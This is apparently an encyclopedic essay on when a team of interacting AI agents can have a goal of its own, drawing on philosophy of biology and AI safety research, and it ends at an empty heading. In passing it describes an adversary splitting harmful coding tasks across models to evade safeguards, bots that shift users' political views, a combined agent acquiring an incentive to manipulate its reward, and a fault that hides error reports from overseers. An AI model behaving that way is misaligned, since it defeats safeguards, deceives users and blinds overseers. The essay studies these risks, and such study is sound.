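# When a system of many interacting AI agents can be said to have a goal

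## What the question asks

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs, called its members, that work on related tasks and respond to what the others do. In many current systems the members are language models that can plan, use software and send one another messages. Some researchers worry that a group of simple, individually harmless agents might together form a larger agent with a goal that no member has. Whether that could happen depends partly on facts about AI and partly on what it would mean for a group to have a goal. Biologists and philosophers faced the second problem long before AI, in arguments about hearts, animals and ecosystems, and it also arises whenever someone says that a market wants growth.

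### The worry about a larger agent

The worry applies to a proposal that was meant to make AI safer. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that highly capable AI need not be a single mind-like agent. It could be a large collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text, that together could do whatever a general agent could. Many people in AI safety assumed that a system of rational agents must itself act as one rational agent. Drexler called the case for this "extraordinarily weak". There is no standard way to add up the members' preferences, and members can compete or criticise one another's proposals. A user can also choose between rival members, which would not be possible if they were really a single entity.

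Drexler warned that coupled services might develop risky agent-like behaviour that no one intended. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) conclude from this in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that the safety of a world of narrow services depends on preventing unwanted collective agents, or "super-agents", from forming among them.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues (2025) distinguish two dangers, emergent capabilities and emergent goals. A termite colony has an emergent capability because it can build a mound and a single termite cannot. The goal of building a mound also predicts the colony's behaviour well, though it would be odd to model a single termite as having that goal. In their hypothetical AI example, the moderation bots on a social network systematically shift users' political views, although each bot is programmed only to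 raise engagement or to filter out unwanted posts.

They acknowledged that this was speculation. In February 2025 they knew of simple, termite-inspired robots that build large structures without central control, but they knew of no collective agency among advanced agents such as those that run on language models. Later work has found group-level biases, which fall well short of goals. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that coordination can amplify, create or overturn the biases of individual models.

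A group's capabilities are easier to demonstrate than its goals. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt in which an adversary divided harmful programming tasks between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few. When the task was to produce vulnerable code, single models succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the combination succeeded 43% of the time. Combining the models made the task more achievable, but the adversary supplied the goal, so the experiment is no evidence that a group can acquire a goal of its own.

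### Five meanings of "the system's goal"

A software company might run a team of AI agents. A planner divides up the work, several coders write changes to a program, a tester runs a set of checks on the program, and a reviewer decides which changes to merge into the shared code. "The team's goal" could mean any of five things.

The company set the team up to reduce complaints about bugs, which is *a purpose its designer gave it*. The team had this purpose before the agents wrote any code, and keeps it even if they never fix anything. A designer's purpose is a poor guide to behaviour when agents start without assigned roles and researchers wait to see what structure emerges from their interactions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes open-ended simulations of this kind.

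The company may instead have instructed every agent to make all the checks pass. The agents then have *a goal all members share*. An observer can confirm this by checking each agent separately, and it would remain true if the agents never exchanged a message. Many useful teams have no such goal. For example, the tester might earn credit for finding faults and the coders for getting code past the tester, and the company may welcome the conflict.

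Someone who says the team is there to keep bad changes out may be thinking of the reviewer. Keeping bad changes out is *a function of one part*, meaning what that part is for within the system.

A system can also have *an outcome it tends towards*. Coders add code more readily than they delete it, so the program gets longer every month. No one asked for this, and nothing in the team protects it, so the growth stops once the company tells the coders to remove unused code. Drexler calls the tendencies of a whole system "tropisms", borrowing the botanists' word for a plant's turning towards light. A large economy of AI services would tend to preserve itself and gain resources because local incentives favour each step, even though no agent plans the result. Drexler compares calling this a will to attributing a will to an ecosystem or an economy. That can be a useful way of looking at the system,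 but such a tendency is not equivalent to a will.

Now suppose that the team merges about fifty changes a day, although no agent's instructions include a number. When the company withdraws two coders, the planner starts assigning smaller jobs, and the count recovers. When the company makes the reviewer stricter, the coders start splitting large changes into pieces that pass one at a time, and the count recovers again. At this point people begin to say that the team itself has a goal, meaning *a goal of the whole*, or system-level goal.

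Anyone who wants to stop a behaviour needs to know which of these it is. One new instruction stopped the growth in the program's length, but the merge count rose again after two different interventions, so blocking a third route might not keep it down either.

The moderation bots example is ambiguous in this respect. Users' views may shift because one-sided posts hold attention, in which case the shift is a by-product and would end once engagement no longer depended on it. To show that the shift is a goal in the same sense as the merge count, one would want to see it resume by other means after someone had blocked it. Hammond and colleagues use a weaker standard, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and ascribe a goal wherever doing so helps predict what the system does. Much of the disagreement over collective goals is about whether that standard is strict enough.

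### Why a function is not yet a goal

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. Writers sometimes call pumping the heart's goal, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) does in passing. This does little harm in conversation, but the present question requires distinguishing goals from functions.

A hungry fox adjusts its behavior to get food. If the henhouse is locked, it tries the bins, and if a dog guards the bins, it waits until dark. A heart, by contrast, goes on pumping even when this drains the animal's blood through a wound. The heart has a real function, but if anything here pursues a goal, it is the whole animal. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini argue that organisms pursue goals such as survival, and that a part has a function because it contributes to those goals.

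Some functions don't lead back to a goal in this way. A car's pistons contribute to its capacity to carry people, and on one well-known analysis that is enough to give them a function, but the car has no goal. Goals can also occur without functions. A stray cat in a warehouse pursues food but may have no function there. So a complete account of what the planner, the coders, the tester and the reviewer are for would not settle whether their team has a goal.

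### Why biologists distrusted talk of purpose

Before Darwin, the leading explanation of why living things seem designed for certain ends was that God had designed them. An eye's purpose was the one God gave it, much as the coding team's first purpose was the one the company gave it. Natural selection explained how creatures come to fit their surroundings without a designer, but biologists kept the old vocabulary. They still ask, for instance, about the function of stotting, the stiff-legged leaping of gazelles. Without a designer, it was no longer obvious what could make an answer to such a question true.

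The biologist Ernst Mayr gave four reasons in 1988 why such language remained controversial, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) sets out in its 2026 revision:

1. It seems to bring in a special life force, like the "entelechy" that Hans Driesch proposed in 1908.
2. It seems to require backward causation, with a later result explaining an earlier event. In an embryo the heart forms before there is any blood, as 1000-Word Philosophy points out, so that heart's pumping cannot have helped to bring it into being.
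3. It therefore seems to conflict with mechanistic explanation, which has no room for life forces or for causes that lie in the future.
4. It seems to put minds where there are none.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff added in 1995 the complaint that no one can test claims about purpose.

All of this applies to groups with very little change. Explaining the coding team's behavior by an unexplained "group mind" would only name the thing that needs explaining, as the life force once did for embryos. Something already present in the team must have caused the coders to split their changes, since the fifty merges that resulted came later and cannot have been the cause. The worry about minds takes an odd form with AI because a member's instructions may state its goal, but that does not give the team as a whole a goal.

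Most philosophers of biology responded with naturalistic accounts. They tried to explain what makes a claim about purpose true using facts that involve no mind, such as a trait's history or the way an organism keeps itself going.

### Four tests

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually want three things from a naturalistic theory of function. These have become the customary standard, though they are not strict conditions and not everyone accepts them. It is reasonable to apply them to theories of goals as well.

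Attributing a goal to a system should *explain something* about its behaviour, and an attribution that fits any behaviour explains nothing. Economists represent what an agent wants by a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, higher for better. If a stone's utility function assigns the same number to every outcome, then whatever the stone does is the best it could have done, and it qualifies as a perfectly rational agent. Jørgensen and colleagues observe that such a description yields no false predictions and no substantial ones either. "The team is doing what it wants" can be empty in the same way, unless the speaker can name some behaviour that would count against it.

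It should also *distinguish a function or goal from a lucky effect*. Noses hold up glasses, but no one thinks that is what noses are for. Similarly, if the coding team's error messages turn out to be good teaching material for trainees, that is a lucky effect and does not make training people one of the team's goals.

A theory of when a system has a goal should also *allow for failure*. A diseased heart that can barely pump is still for pumping, which is why a doctor calls it diseased, and a fox that catches nothing all night has still been hunting. A theory that equates a system's goal with whatever the system ends up doing fails this requirement, because no system could ever miss its goal. The requirement has serious opponents, including Robert Cummins, who in 1975 analysed functions as contributions to the capacities of a larger system. On his analysis, a heart with a hole in it that no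 longer circulates enough blood lacks the function of circulating blood. Perhaps biologists can accept that result, but it would be awkward for AI safety, where people often attribute a goal to a group in order to say that it is heading for a bad outcome before it gets there.

A further test for systems with members is whether the system-level goal *adds information to a list of the members' goals*. If every coder has the goal of making the checks pass, "the team wants the checks to pass" may be mere shorthand for that. The statement passes the test if an observer can also learn from it something the list leaves out, such as who will take over when a coder drops out. The team's goal can still have the same content as the members' goals. Hammond and colleagues draw a similar line between emergent behaviour and mere accumulation, and *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025)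 uses a statistical measure of "synergy" between the parts to contrast integrated groups of agents with loose aggregations. Integration is not sufficient for a system to have a goal, since drivers in a traffic jam respond to one another from second to second but the jam has no goal.

The actor–critic design, a common way of training programs by reward, seems to produce a system with a goal that neither of its two parts has. The critic is trained to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses actions that will score well with the critic. Neither part maximises reward, yet the pair behaves like a single agent that does. Jørgensen and colleagues prove, for a simple one-step version, that the single-agent description is a faithful summary of the two-part system. A standard analysis of incentives, applied to the actor and the critic separately, finds that neither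 has an incentive to manipulate the state of the world on which the reward depends, but the combined agent does have one.

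## Goals as persistent and flexible behaviour

The coding team's merge count recovered after the company withdrew two coders, and it recovered in a different way after the reviewer became stricter. According to a view that engineers and philosophers developed between the 1940s and the 1970s, a system needs little more than this kind of behaviour to have a goal. It has a goal if it reaches some outcome despite disturbances and from many different starting points. An observer who accepts this view does not need to find a wish or a plan inside the system or know who built it.

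### Purpose as the correction of error

The view grew out of weapons design. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces its founding paper to an attempt during the Second World War to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. In that paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) asked what makes the behaviour of an animal or a machine purposeful. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A machine can serve a purpose without having a goal in this sense. A clock is designed to tell the time, but its hands move towards no final condition, and a gun works the same way whether or not anyone aims it. A torpedo that steers itself towards its target does have a goal.

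Unlike the clock, the torpedo has negative feedback. Feedback means that some of a device's output returns to it as input, and it is negative when the returning signal counteracts the device's error. In the simplest case, let e be the angle between the torpedo's heading and the direction of a distant, stationary ship. If the rudder turns the torpedo back at a rate of ke, where k is a positive number, the error shrinks over time as e(t) = e(0)·exp(−kt). The torpedo can therefore start out facing almost any direction, and if a current pushes it off course, the same rule corrects the new error. The rule uses only the present error, so the later hit does not have to cause the earlier turn, which answers the old worry about backward causation.

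Feedback explains fast movements less well. A snake striking at a frog gets no signals from the frog once the strike has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, although they also held that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some stage.

### Persistence and plasticity

Later writers tried to describe the pattern of behaviour without tying it to one kind of mechanism. Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) looked at how an animal's action fits its circumstances. A falcon that dives left as a pigeon swerves left may only be lucky. Its dive is aimed at the pigeon if the falcon would have dived right had the pigeon swerved right. In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite treated behaviour as more plastic the wider the range of circumstances in which it would lead to the same outcome.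 Ernest Nagel, another philosopher of science, worked out the most systematic version in 1961 and revised it in the 1970s.

*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) condenses this tradition into two definitions. A system has *plasticity* with respect to an outcome if it reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It has *persistence* if, for some range of disturbances, it makes compensating changes that keep it on a path to the outcome. A disturbance here is something that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated. If the company withdraws a coder who never did any work, the team does not show persistence by carrying on, because it had nothing to compensate for.

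On this account, a system's goal depends on how it is organised now, and its designer's intentions do not determine it. Tugby notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener illustrated this in 1950 with a weapon that was organised to kill innocent people, although its designer did not intend this.

### A ball, a thermostat and a torpedo

A homing torpedo passes both tests, and so does a thermostat connected to a heater. The heater runs longer if someone opens a window, and it brings the room to twenty degrees whether the room starts out chilly or freezing.

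A ball in a bowl also passes this test, though few people would say that it has the goal of reaching the bottom. Released anywhere inside the rim, the ball comes to rest at the bottom, and it returns there if someone flicks it up the side. For a small displacement x in a round bowl of radius R, the restoring force on a ball of mass m is about −(mg/R)x, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The force is proportional to the displacement and opposite in direction, as the torpedo's correction is to its error, and friction eventually stops the ball. If this were enough for having a goal, a cup of coffee would also have the goal of cooling to room temperature.

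The definitions do exclude some systems. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) points out that a thrown ball deflected by a gust of wind never returns to its earlier path. But many systems that settle into a stable equilibrium satisfy the definitions, and groups often settle into equilibria. Suppose that coders editing the same lines of a program lose some of their work because their changes conflict. When the company withdraws two coders, the others' changes conflict less often, so a larger share gets through and the merge count recovers. The team then satisfies the definitions even though no agent has adjusted anything.

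Rosenblueth and colleagues could exclude the ball because they allowed purpose only in active behaviour, where the object itself supplies the energy. The ball has only the energy that someone gave it by lifting it. But they also classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the bird uses energy that stays outside it. Their rule therefore also excludes a vulture soaring towards a carcass, which surely has the goal of reaching it.

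### Nagel's independence condition

Nagel's solution was to require that the variable a disturbance changes be independent of the variable that compensates for it. This means that the laws of nature must allow any value of one to occur with any value of the other at a given moment. His favourite example was the governor on an engine, which opens the throttle when the engine slows down. A slow engine with a closed throttle is physically possible, and occurs when the linkage breaks. A cold room with the heater off is also possible, as is an off-course torpedo with its rudder straight. In each of these systems, the compensation does not follow from the disturbance alone.

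The position of a ball in a bowl alone determines the force on it, so a ball two centimetres up the side is necessarily pulled back towards the bottom. Nagel concluded that such a system is not goal-directed.

The condition does not succeed as a definition, even though it gives the intuitive answer in all these cases, because whether a system meets it depends on what one holds fixed. If the governor's linkage stays in place, the engine's speed determines the throttle about as firmly as the ball's position determines the pull. If one may break the linkage, one may also flatten the bowl, and a ball two centimetres from the centre of a flat surface stays there because nothing pulls it back. Nagel could answer that the linkage is a special arrangement while the ball merely obeys the law of gravity. But the governor also obeys the laws of nature, and the bowl is also an arrangement, so it is hard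 to see a principled distinction.

Still, the condition suggests asking whether some part of a system that recovers changes in response to the disturbance, and whether an experimenter could disconnect that part while leaving the disturbance in place. In the team whose coders collide less, the collision rate follows from the number of coders and the layout of the program. But the planner that hands out smaller jobs could have kept handing out large ones, so its response needs its own explanation, which makes it more informative to say that the team has a goal. The goal need not be sophisticated, since a thermostat also meets Nagel's condition.

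### Field theory

Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, proposed a different approach in 2012 and developed it with Gunnar Babcock. They treat persistence and plasticity as symptoms of goal-directedness. They argue that these symptoms arise because the thing with the goal moves inside a larger structure that guides it.

In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) explain the torpedo's behaviour by the sound that spreads from the ship and fills the water around it. Wherever a current drags the torpedo, it is still inside this "sound field" and can head for the ship from there. The torpedo needs its electronics and rudder, but they contain no information about where the ship is. They draw the same contrast between two watches. A mechanical watch that has run slow stays slow until someone resets it, while a watch that receives the time from a phone corrects itself wherever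 its owner goes.

A field in this sense can be any physical structure that surrounds a smaller entity and influences it across a region, not only one of the fields of physics. When one billiard ball strikes another, by contrast, two things of similar size affect each other at a point of contact, which Babcock and McShea call "lateral direction". A field typically leaves the entity partly free. The wall of a balloon contains the gas molecules but lets them wander until they hit it, and a bacterium following a trail of food constantly veers off but moves towards the food on average.

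Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, cite experiments on dung beetles as evidence. A beetle that has made a ball of dung needs to roll it away from the pile in a straight line before another beetle steals it. Beetles that could see the Milky Way rolled straight, but they became disoriented when researchers fitted them with small shields that blocked the sky. This shows that the beetles need outside guidance, but not that the sky matters more than the beetle, since a beetle with a clear view and a damaged nervous system would presumably get lost too. Babcock and McShea accept that both are necessary, but they single out the field, here the sky, because only the field carries information about which way to go.

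Babcock and McShea's harder example is the migration of caribou, which often move to escape mosquitoes. Although a single mosquito is much smaller than a caribou and bites one animal at a time, they argue that the whole population acts as a field, surrounding the herd and steering it towards places with fewer insects. The mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic together weigh some 96 million pounds at their summer peak, and can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from a single caribou.

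They offer all of this as an empirical claim about how known goal-directed systems work, not as a definition. They accept that the ball in the bowl is goal-directed to a minimal degree, because gravity guides it. A beetle is much more goal-directed because it contains many further layers of guidance, such as those that regulate its growth and hormones.

### Guided members and the goal of the whole

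According to field theory, a goal belongs to the thing that the field guides, so a group does not necessarily have a goal of its own just because a field guides each of its members.

Moths circling a lamp gather again if someone scatters them, and the whole cluster follows if someone moves the lamp. The cluster is persistent and plastic, but a description of how each moth responds to light covers everything the cluster does. Babcock and McShea say that friendships, laws, advertising and markets guide individual people in a comparable way. Even if they do, it does not follow that a circle of friends or an economy has a goal.

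A team of AI agents might share a task board, a list of open jobs that each agent consults when it finishes one. By these standards the board is a field, because an agent that wanders into a side issue comes back to the list and a new agent can start anywhere on it. So far, only the individual agents have a direction, not the team. Direct messages between them would not be enough to give the team one, because two agents can adjust to each other without the pair heading anywhere in particular, as when two stars orbit each other while drifting through space.

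The case changes if the agents write the board themselves and its contents respond to how the whole team is doing. An embryo works somewhat like this. Its cells secrete substances that form chemical gradients across large parts of its body, and these gradients guide what each cell becomes. McShea and Babcock point out that the gradients lie outside the cells but inside the embryo, so anyone who calls guidance "internal" or "external" should say at what level. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) separates goal-directedness from self-directedness, and argues that how much agency a thing has depends on the number and depth of the fields inside it. By that measure, a team that steers its members through a board it maintains is more of an agent than a team whose members all follow the company's list. One would still want to see the team return to an outcome of its own after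 a disturbance.

### Goals that are missed, missing or ambiguous

The oldest objection to this tradition is that a system can have a goal and fail to reach it. Rosenblueth and colleagues themselves described a machine that chases a moving light but overcorrects, swinging further past the light each time and never reaching it. They compared it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth, until the water spills. The patient is clearly trying to drink, but if having a goal means reaching it, the patient does not have that goal.

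Sometimes the thing a system seeks is not there. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching at a mousehole from which no mouse emerges. If the hole is empty, no signal from a mouse can be guiding the cat.

Tugby shows that the natural reply, that the cat *would* pursue a mouse if one appeared, is hard to make precise. Suppose the cat's owner would put down some salmon just as a mouse came out, and the cat would forget about the mouse. The cat is after a mouse now, but it is false that it would catch one. Requiring the cat's state of mind to stay the same for long enough deals with the salmon, but not with a bird of prey that keeps missing because odd shadows confuse it, since nothing about the bird has changed. One could then exclude obstacles, but the list of possible obstacles is endless. If an obstacle is just anything that prevents the outcome, the claim becomes the trivial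 truth that the bird will catch its prey unless something stops it.

Field theory explains some of these cases well. A torpedo that follows a noisy decoy is inside a real sound field, even though there is no ship. Someone searching for the fountain of youth is harder to explain, because there is no fountain to produce a field. Babcock and McShea suggest that an intention is a field in the brain that surrounds the processes of thought and movement and repeatedly corrects them when they stray. Three years later, McShea and Babcock called this idea speculative and said it lacked positive support.

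Scheffler's cat also raises the problem of multiple goals. It would pursue a bowl of cream as eagerly as a mouse, and its crouching fits both goals. One reply is that a system can have more than one goal. Another is to distinguish which system has which goal. Babcock and McShea imagine an organism that moves towards light when young and away from it later, because a gene has switched. They identify two goal-directed systems in this case. The organism moves in response to the light, and a separate process inside it makes sure that the gene switches at the right time.

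We can't tell from either reply what the cat was crouching for, and the coding team raises the same problem. The merge count would recover if the team were keeping it at fifty, but also if the team were keeping every coder busy. We can only find out which by an intervention that separates the two, such as giving the coders plenty of work that never leads to a merge. If the count still recovers, the team's goal was not to keep every coder busy.

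### Too many goals, or real dispositions

*Living systems are targeted* (García-Valdecasas, 2025) objects that field theory counts too many physical processes as purposeful. It argues that the theory overlooks the difference between "terminal" and "targeted" processes. A terminal process, such as a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, runs down towards equilibrium as its energy disperses. In a targeted process, a living thing uses terminal processes to stay away from equilibrium and generates its own sources of guidance. The objection continues work that García-Valdecasas began with Terrence Deacon. *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* (Deacon and García-Valdecasas, 2023) looked to thermodynamics for a foundation for purpose.

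Babcock and McShea reply to the general charge of permissiveness by arguing that the concept of a field is no looser than that of a mechanism, which biologists readily use. They add that a scale running from the ball to the beetle leaves room to study how purpose grew more complex as life began, while anyone who draws a sharp line would have to explain why purpose appeared at exactly that moment. These are reasonable points about biology, but they are less helpful for deciding whether a particular group's goal is worth worrying about, because on their scale even the ball is goal-directed to some degree.

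The distinction between terminal and targeted processes would not serve that purpose well either. A homing torpedo does nothing to keep itself in existence beyond its one voyage, and a team of AI agents runs on computers that a company maintains. If only self-sustaining things had goals, neither would have one, yet there is good reason to say that the torpedo has the goal of hitting a ship.

Tugby considers a different possibility, that goal-directedness is a disposition, or "power", in its own right. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and it remains fragile when packed in foam. Many philosophers treat fragility as a real property of the glass that explains why it would break in some circumstances and not in others, and have given up trying to define it by what would happen in every circumstance. A system's goal-directedness could be a disposition of this kind, shown in flexible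 behaviour that persists despite obstacles. The cat at the empty hole would then have its goal in the same way that the packed glass has its fragility.

This view makes good sense of failure, but it has problems. Tugby acknowledges that someone must still say how plastic and persistent a disposition has to be, since with a low threshold almost every disposition would count. It is also unclear whether the view allows for impossible goals, such as squaring the circle, since it is unclear whether anything can have a disposition to achieve them. Investigators still have to find out what a system's goal is by disturbing the system and watching it. But they should read the results differently, because one failure to recover no longer proves that the goal was absent, just as one safe landing doesn't prove that a glass is unbreakable.

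### A protocol for a team of AI agents

A team of AI agents is easier to experiment on than a falcon or an economy. An experimenter can save the state of the whole team, start many copies from that point, disturb some of them and leave the others alone. The undisturbed copies are needed for comparison because a quantity that varies at random will sometimes return to its earlier value without the team doing anything to correct it.

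Before starting, the experimenter should write down the outcome, the tolerance and the time allowed for recovery. For the coding team, this might be between forty-five and fifty-five merges a day, restored within a week. Otherwise, almost any result could be counted as a recovery.

1. *Remove a member.* Withdraw each agent in turn, including the planner. If the count recovers whichever agent goes, no single member is responsible for it. If it recovers from every loss except the planner's, the planner may be the one with the goal. That is not certain, since an animal without a brain pursues nothing either, so the experimenter should also check whether the planner's instructions mention a number.
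2. *Block a route.* Forbid the coders to split large changes into pieces, for example, or make the reviewer stricter. To check that a stricter reviewer really is a disturbance, give it a recorded week of the coders' old submissions. If it still accepts fifty a day, the team has nothing to compensate for.
3. *Change the start.* Begin some copies at ten merges a day and others at a hundred and twenty, and give some a different program to work on. A team that climbs from ten but stays at a hundred and twenty is producing as much as it can, and fifty was only its limit under the old conditions.
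4. *Hide the guidance.* This is the equivalent of the beetle's shield. If the agents can see a running total of merges, remove it from some copies and falsify it in others. A team that slows down when the display reads seventy, although the true count is forty, is steering by the display.
5. *Record whether the outcome survives, and how.* Note how often the count returns across the copies, how long it takes, and which agents changed what they were doing. Jong Gwan Lee and McShea proposed measures along these lines in 2020, scoring persistence by how reliably an entity returns after a disturbance, and plasticity by how well it finds its way from different distances.

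These tests can show that the total is robust, but to show that the team keeps it so, the experimenter also has to run the members separately. Suppose five coders are each instructed to complete ten changes a day. Each will find ways round a strict reviewer, and together they will produce fifty merges a day even if they never exchange a message. When the company withdraws two of them, though, the count should fall to thirty and stay there. If the remaining three speed up until the total is back at fifty, their individual instructions cannot explain it, and the experimenter should look for the cause in the planner's assignments, the task board or the messages between the coders.

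## Purposes that come from a history of selection

Disturbing a team of agents and watching it recover shows what the team does now, but not how it came to be that way. Many philosophers of biology think that purpose depends on that history. According to the leading hypothesis, zebras have stripes because biting flies avoid landing on striped surfaces, so striped zebras left more foals than plain ones. If that is right, the stripes are for deterring flies, since this effect explains why zebras still have them. Philosophers devised this theory for the parts and traits of organisms, and applying it to the goal of a whole group takes a further step.

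### Wright's definition

Most theories of this kind descend from a definition that the philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973. To say that the function of X is Z means that:

(a) X is there because it does Z, and
(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

On Wright's view, the function of a heart is to pump blood, because hearts are there because they pump blood and the pumping is a consequence of their being there. Hearts also thump, but that isn't why they are there. Many older definitions explained a function as a contribution to some goal, while Wright's doesn't mention goals. A part can contribute to a goal by luck, so what matters on his view is whether the contribution explains why the part is there. The reviewer in the coding team has the function of keeping bad changes out if that is why the company keeps a reviewer.

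Christopher Boorse objected in 1976 that things with no function also satisfy the definition. In Godfrey-Smith's version, a small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger rock, and the current would wash the small rock away if it did not. The small rock is therefore there because it holds up the larger one, and it holds up the larger one as a result of being there, but nobody thinks this is its function.

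Software can produce the same pattern. Suppose a fault in the coding team's logging program stops error reports from reaching the planner, including any report of the fault itself. The fault persists because it blocks the reports. Otherwise, someone would have repaired it. By Wright's definition, blocking reports is therefore its function. This makes the definition awkward to apply to groups, where many things last only because they hinder their own removal.

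### Copies of things that worked

Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) holds that, roughly, a thing has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier things that performed that function and exists partly because they did. The rock has no function of this kind because it is not a copy of anything. A thing can also derive a function from whatever produced it, if the producer's own function is to bring about some result by making things of that sort. Karen Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) defines a trait's proper function in explicitly Darwinian terms, as the effect for which natural selection selected it.

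*Function and Selection Beyond Externalism* (Rama 2025) sets out Marc Artiga's recent version, which has four conditions. Applied to the stripes, they require that foals tend to resemble their parents, that zebras once differed in whether they had stripes that deterred flies, that those with such stripes left more offspring, and that they did so partly because the stripes deterred flies. The last condition excludes traits that are merely inherited along with useful ones. For example, heart muscle is red, as *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon 2023) points out. Each generation inherits the colour together with the ability to pump, but no animal left more offspring because its heart was red.

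Such a theory can account for failure, because a thing's function depends on its history, while its abilities depend on its present condition. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because it descends from hearts that pumped. The theory also distinguishes functions from good luck, sometimes even when the luck looks like design. In many invertebrates, heat speeds up development and makes the adults smaller. Fruit flies benefit from being large where the air is dry, because large flies lose moisture more slowly. Godfrey-Smith describes a Middle Eastern population in which the dry places are also cool, so the flies grow large where they need to. Around Puerto Rico the dry places are warm, so the same chemistry makes the flies smaller where they would benefit from being large. He denies that this chemistry has the function of adjusting the flies' size, even in the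 Middle Eastern population, because it is an inevitable result of how their metabolism works.

Groups of AI agents can also benefit by luck in this way. Agents that run on the same language model may understand one another's messages unusually well. If a company chose that model because it was cheap, easy communication is a benefit of the choice but does not explain it.

Many people find one consequence of the theory absurd. Millikan imagines scattered molecules coming together by accident to form an exact double of a living person. The double's heart pumps, but pumping is not its function, because the heart has no ancestors. Millikan accepts this and compares the double to fool's gold. She is trying to say what functions are in nature, as chemists do when they say that water is H₂O, and nothing so complex arises in nature without a history of selection.

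That reply works less well for AI, where two identical things can easily have different histories. One company might try hundreds of sets of instructions for a coding team and keep the set that fixed the most bugs. Another might write the same instructions on its first attempt. The two teams will behave the same way, although only the first company's instructions have a history of selection. Anyone predicting what the second team will do can ignore this difference.

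### Lasting without leaving copies

Justin Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that it is arbitrary to require copying. A growing brain forms more connections between its neurons than it keeps, and some outlast others because of what they do, although connections don't reproduce. An animal that tries running, jumping and pulling a lever, but gets food only from the lever, will keep pulling it. In both cases, a past effect explains why something is still there, we can distinguish that effect from a lucky one, and the thing can later fail to produce it. People give these same reasons for accepting the theory for copied traits, so Garson thinks they should accept it here too. On his definition, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it caused the trait to leave more copies than its rivals in a population, or to outlast them, which he calls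 *differential retention*.

Critics replied that Garson's theory gives functions to rocks. Soft rocks on a beach wear away and hard ones remain, so the hard rocks are there because they resist erosion, yet a hard rock that crumbles has not malfunctioned. Garson first answered that the rocks are not a population, because the erosion of one has no effect on the others. Neander then offered the counterexample of a pile of rocks that grind against one another in the waves. Garson replied that each member of a population must affect many others, not only its neighbours, and his critics responded with the examples of a rockfall and a rock tumbler, where any rock may hit any other.

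Garson has since amended the definition. The members of a population must now be of the same type and must affect one another's prospects by using a common resource. Animals at a waterhole, for example, can leave each other less to drink or help each other reach the water. The amendment excludes a rock that wears down its neighbour, because the rock uses up nothing the neighbour needs. Garson adds that requiring copying again would not exclude every odd case. Clay crystals can probably undergo a kind of natural selection, and one philosopher has imagined a faulty machine that duplicates smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones.

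The amended definition may still be too broad. Candles in a sealed jar draw on the same oxygen, and a flame that can burn with little oxygen will outlast the rest for that reason. The definition would seem to give that ability a function, yet Garson himself lists candle flames among the things that have no functions. Pierrick Bourrat, another of his critics, would let the definition cover the rocks and treat them as an uninteresting case. This seems acceptable for the study of AI teams, where it is useful to learn that one team outlasted its rivals because users liked its confident tone, whether or not that effect is called a function. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology* (Dussault and Bouchard, 2025) considers whether Garson's version also suits ecosystems.

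### Unity of purpose

A zebra's stripes have a function, while the zebra as a whole has goals, such as getting to the waterhole. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that it makes sense to move from the functions of an organism's traits to a goal of the whole organism only if it has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. For an organism, that goal is fitness, roughly its success in surviving and reproducing.

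*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) gives examples in which this unity partly breaks down. Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy every sperm carrying a Y. These males produce far fewer sperm than others, but the X chromosome benefits. An ant infected with a parasite called the liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep is likely to eat it. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. During the day, the same ant forages. Each behavior has a good explanation, but a biologist who looks for one goal behind both will misunderstand the ant.

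Such cases are exceptions because organisms have evolved ways of suppressing conflict among their parts. When an animal makes sperm or eggs, for instance, each of its two versions of a gene normally has an equal chance of getting into any one of them. A gene that cannot increase its chance at the expense of others spreads best when the whole animal reproduces well. Selection among animals favours arrangements like this, since those whose genes or cells work against one another tend to leave fewer offspring.

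Groups can also suppress conflict. Worker honeybees eat the eggs that other workers lay, so a worker gains little by trying to reproduce at the colony's expense. But members' selfish interests often persist, and Okasha concludes that only groups resembling superorganisms count as agents. Wilson, in a review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, objects that unity of purpose comes in degrees. If a single trait that evolved for some other reason destroyed that unity, hardly any organism would be an agent, and people remain agents despite a good deal of inner conflict. Wilson is surely right, so it is worth asking how much conflict a given group contains.

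### Two teams of four

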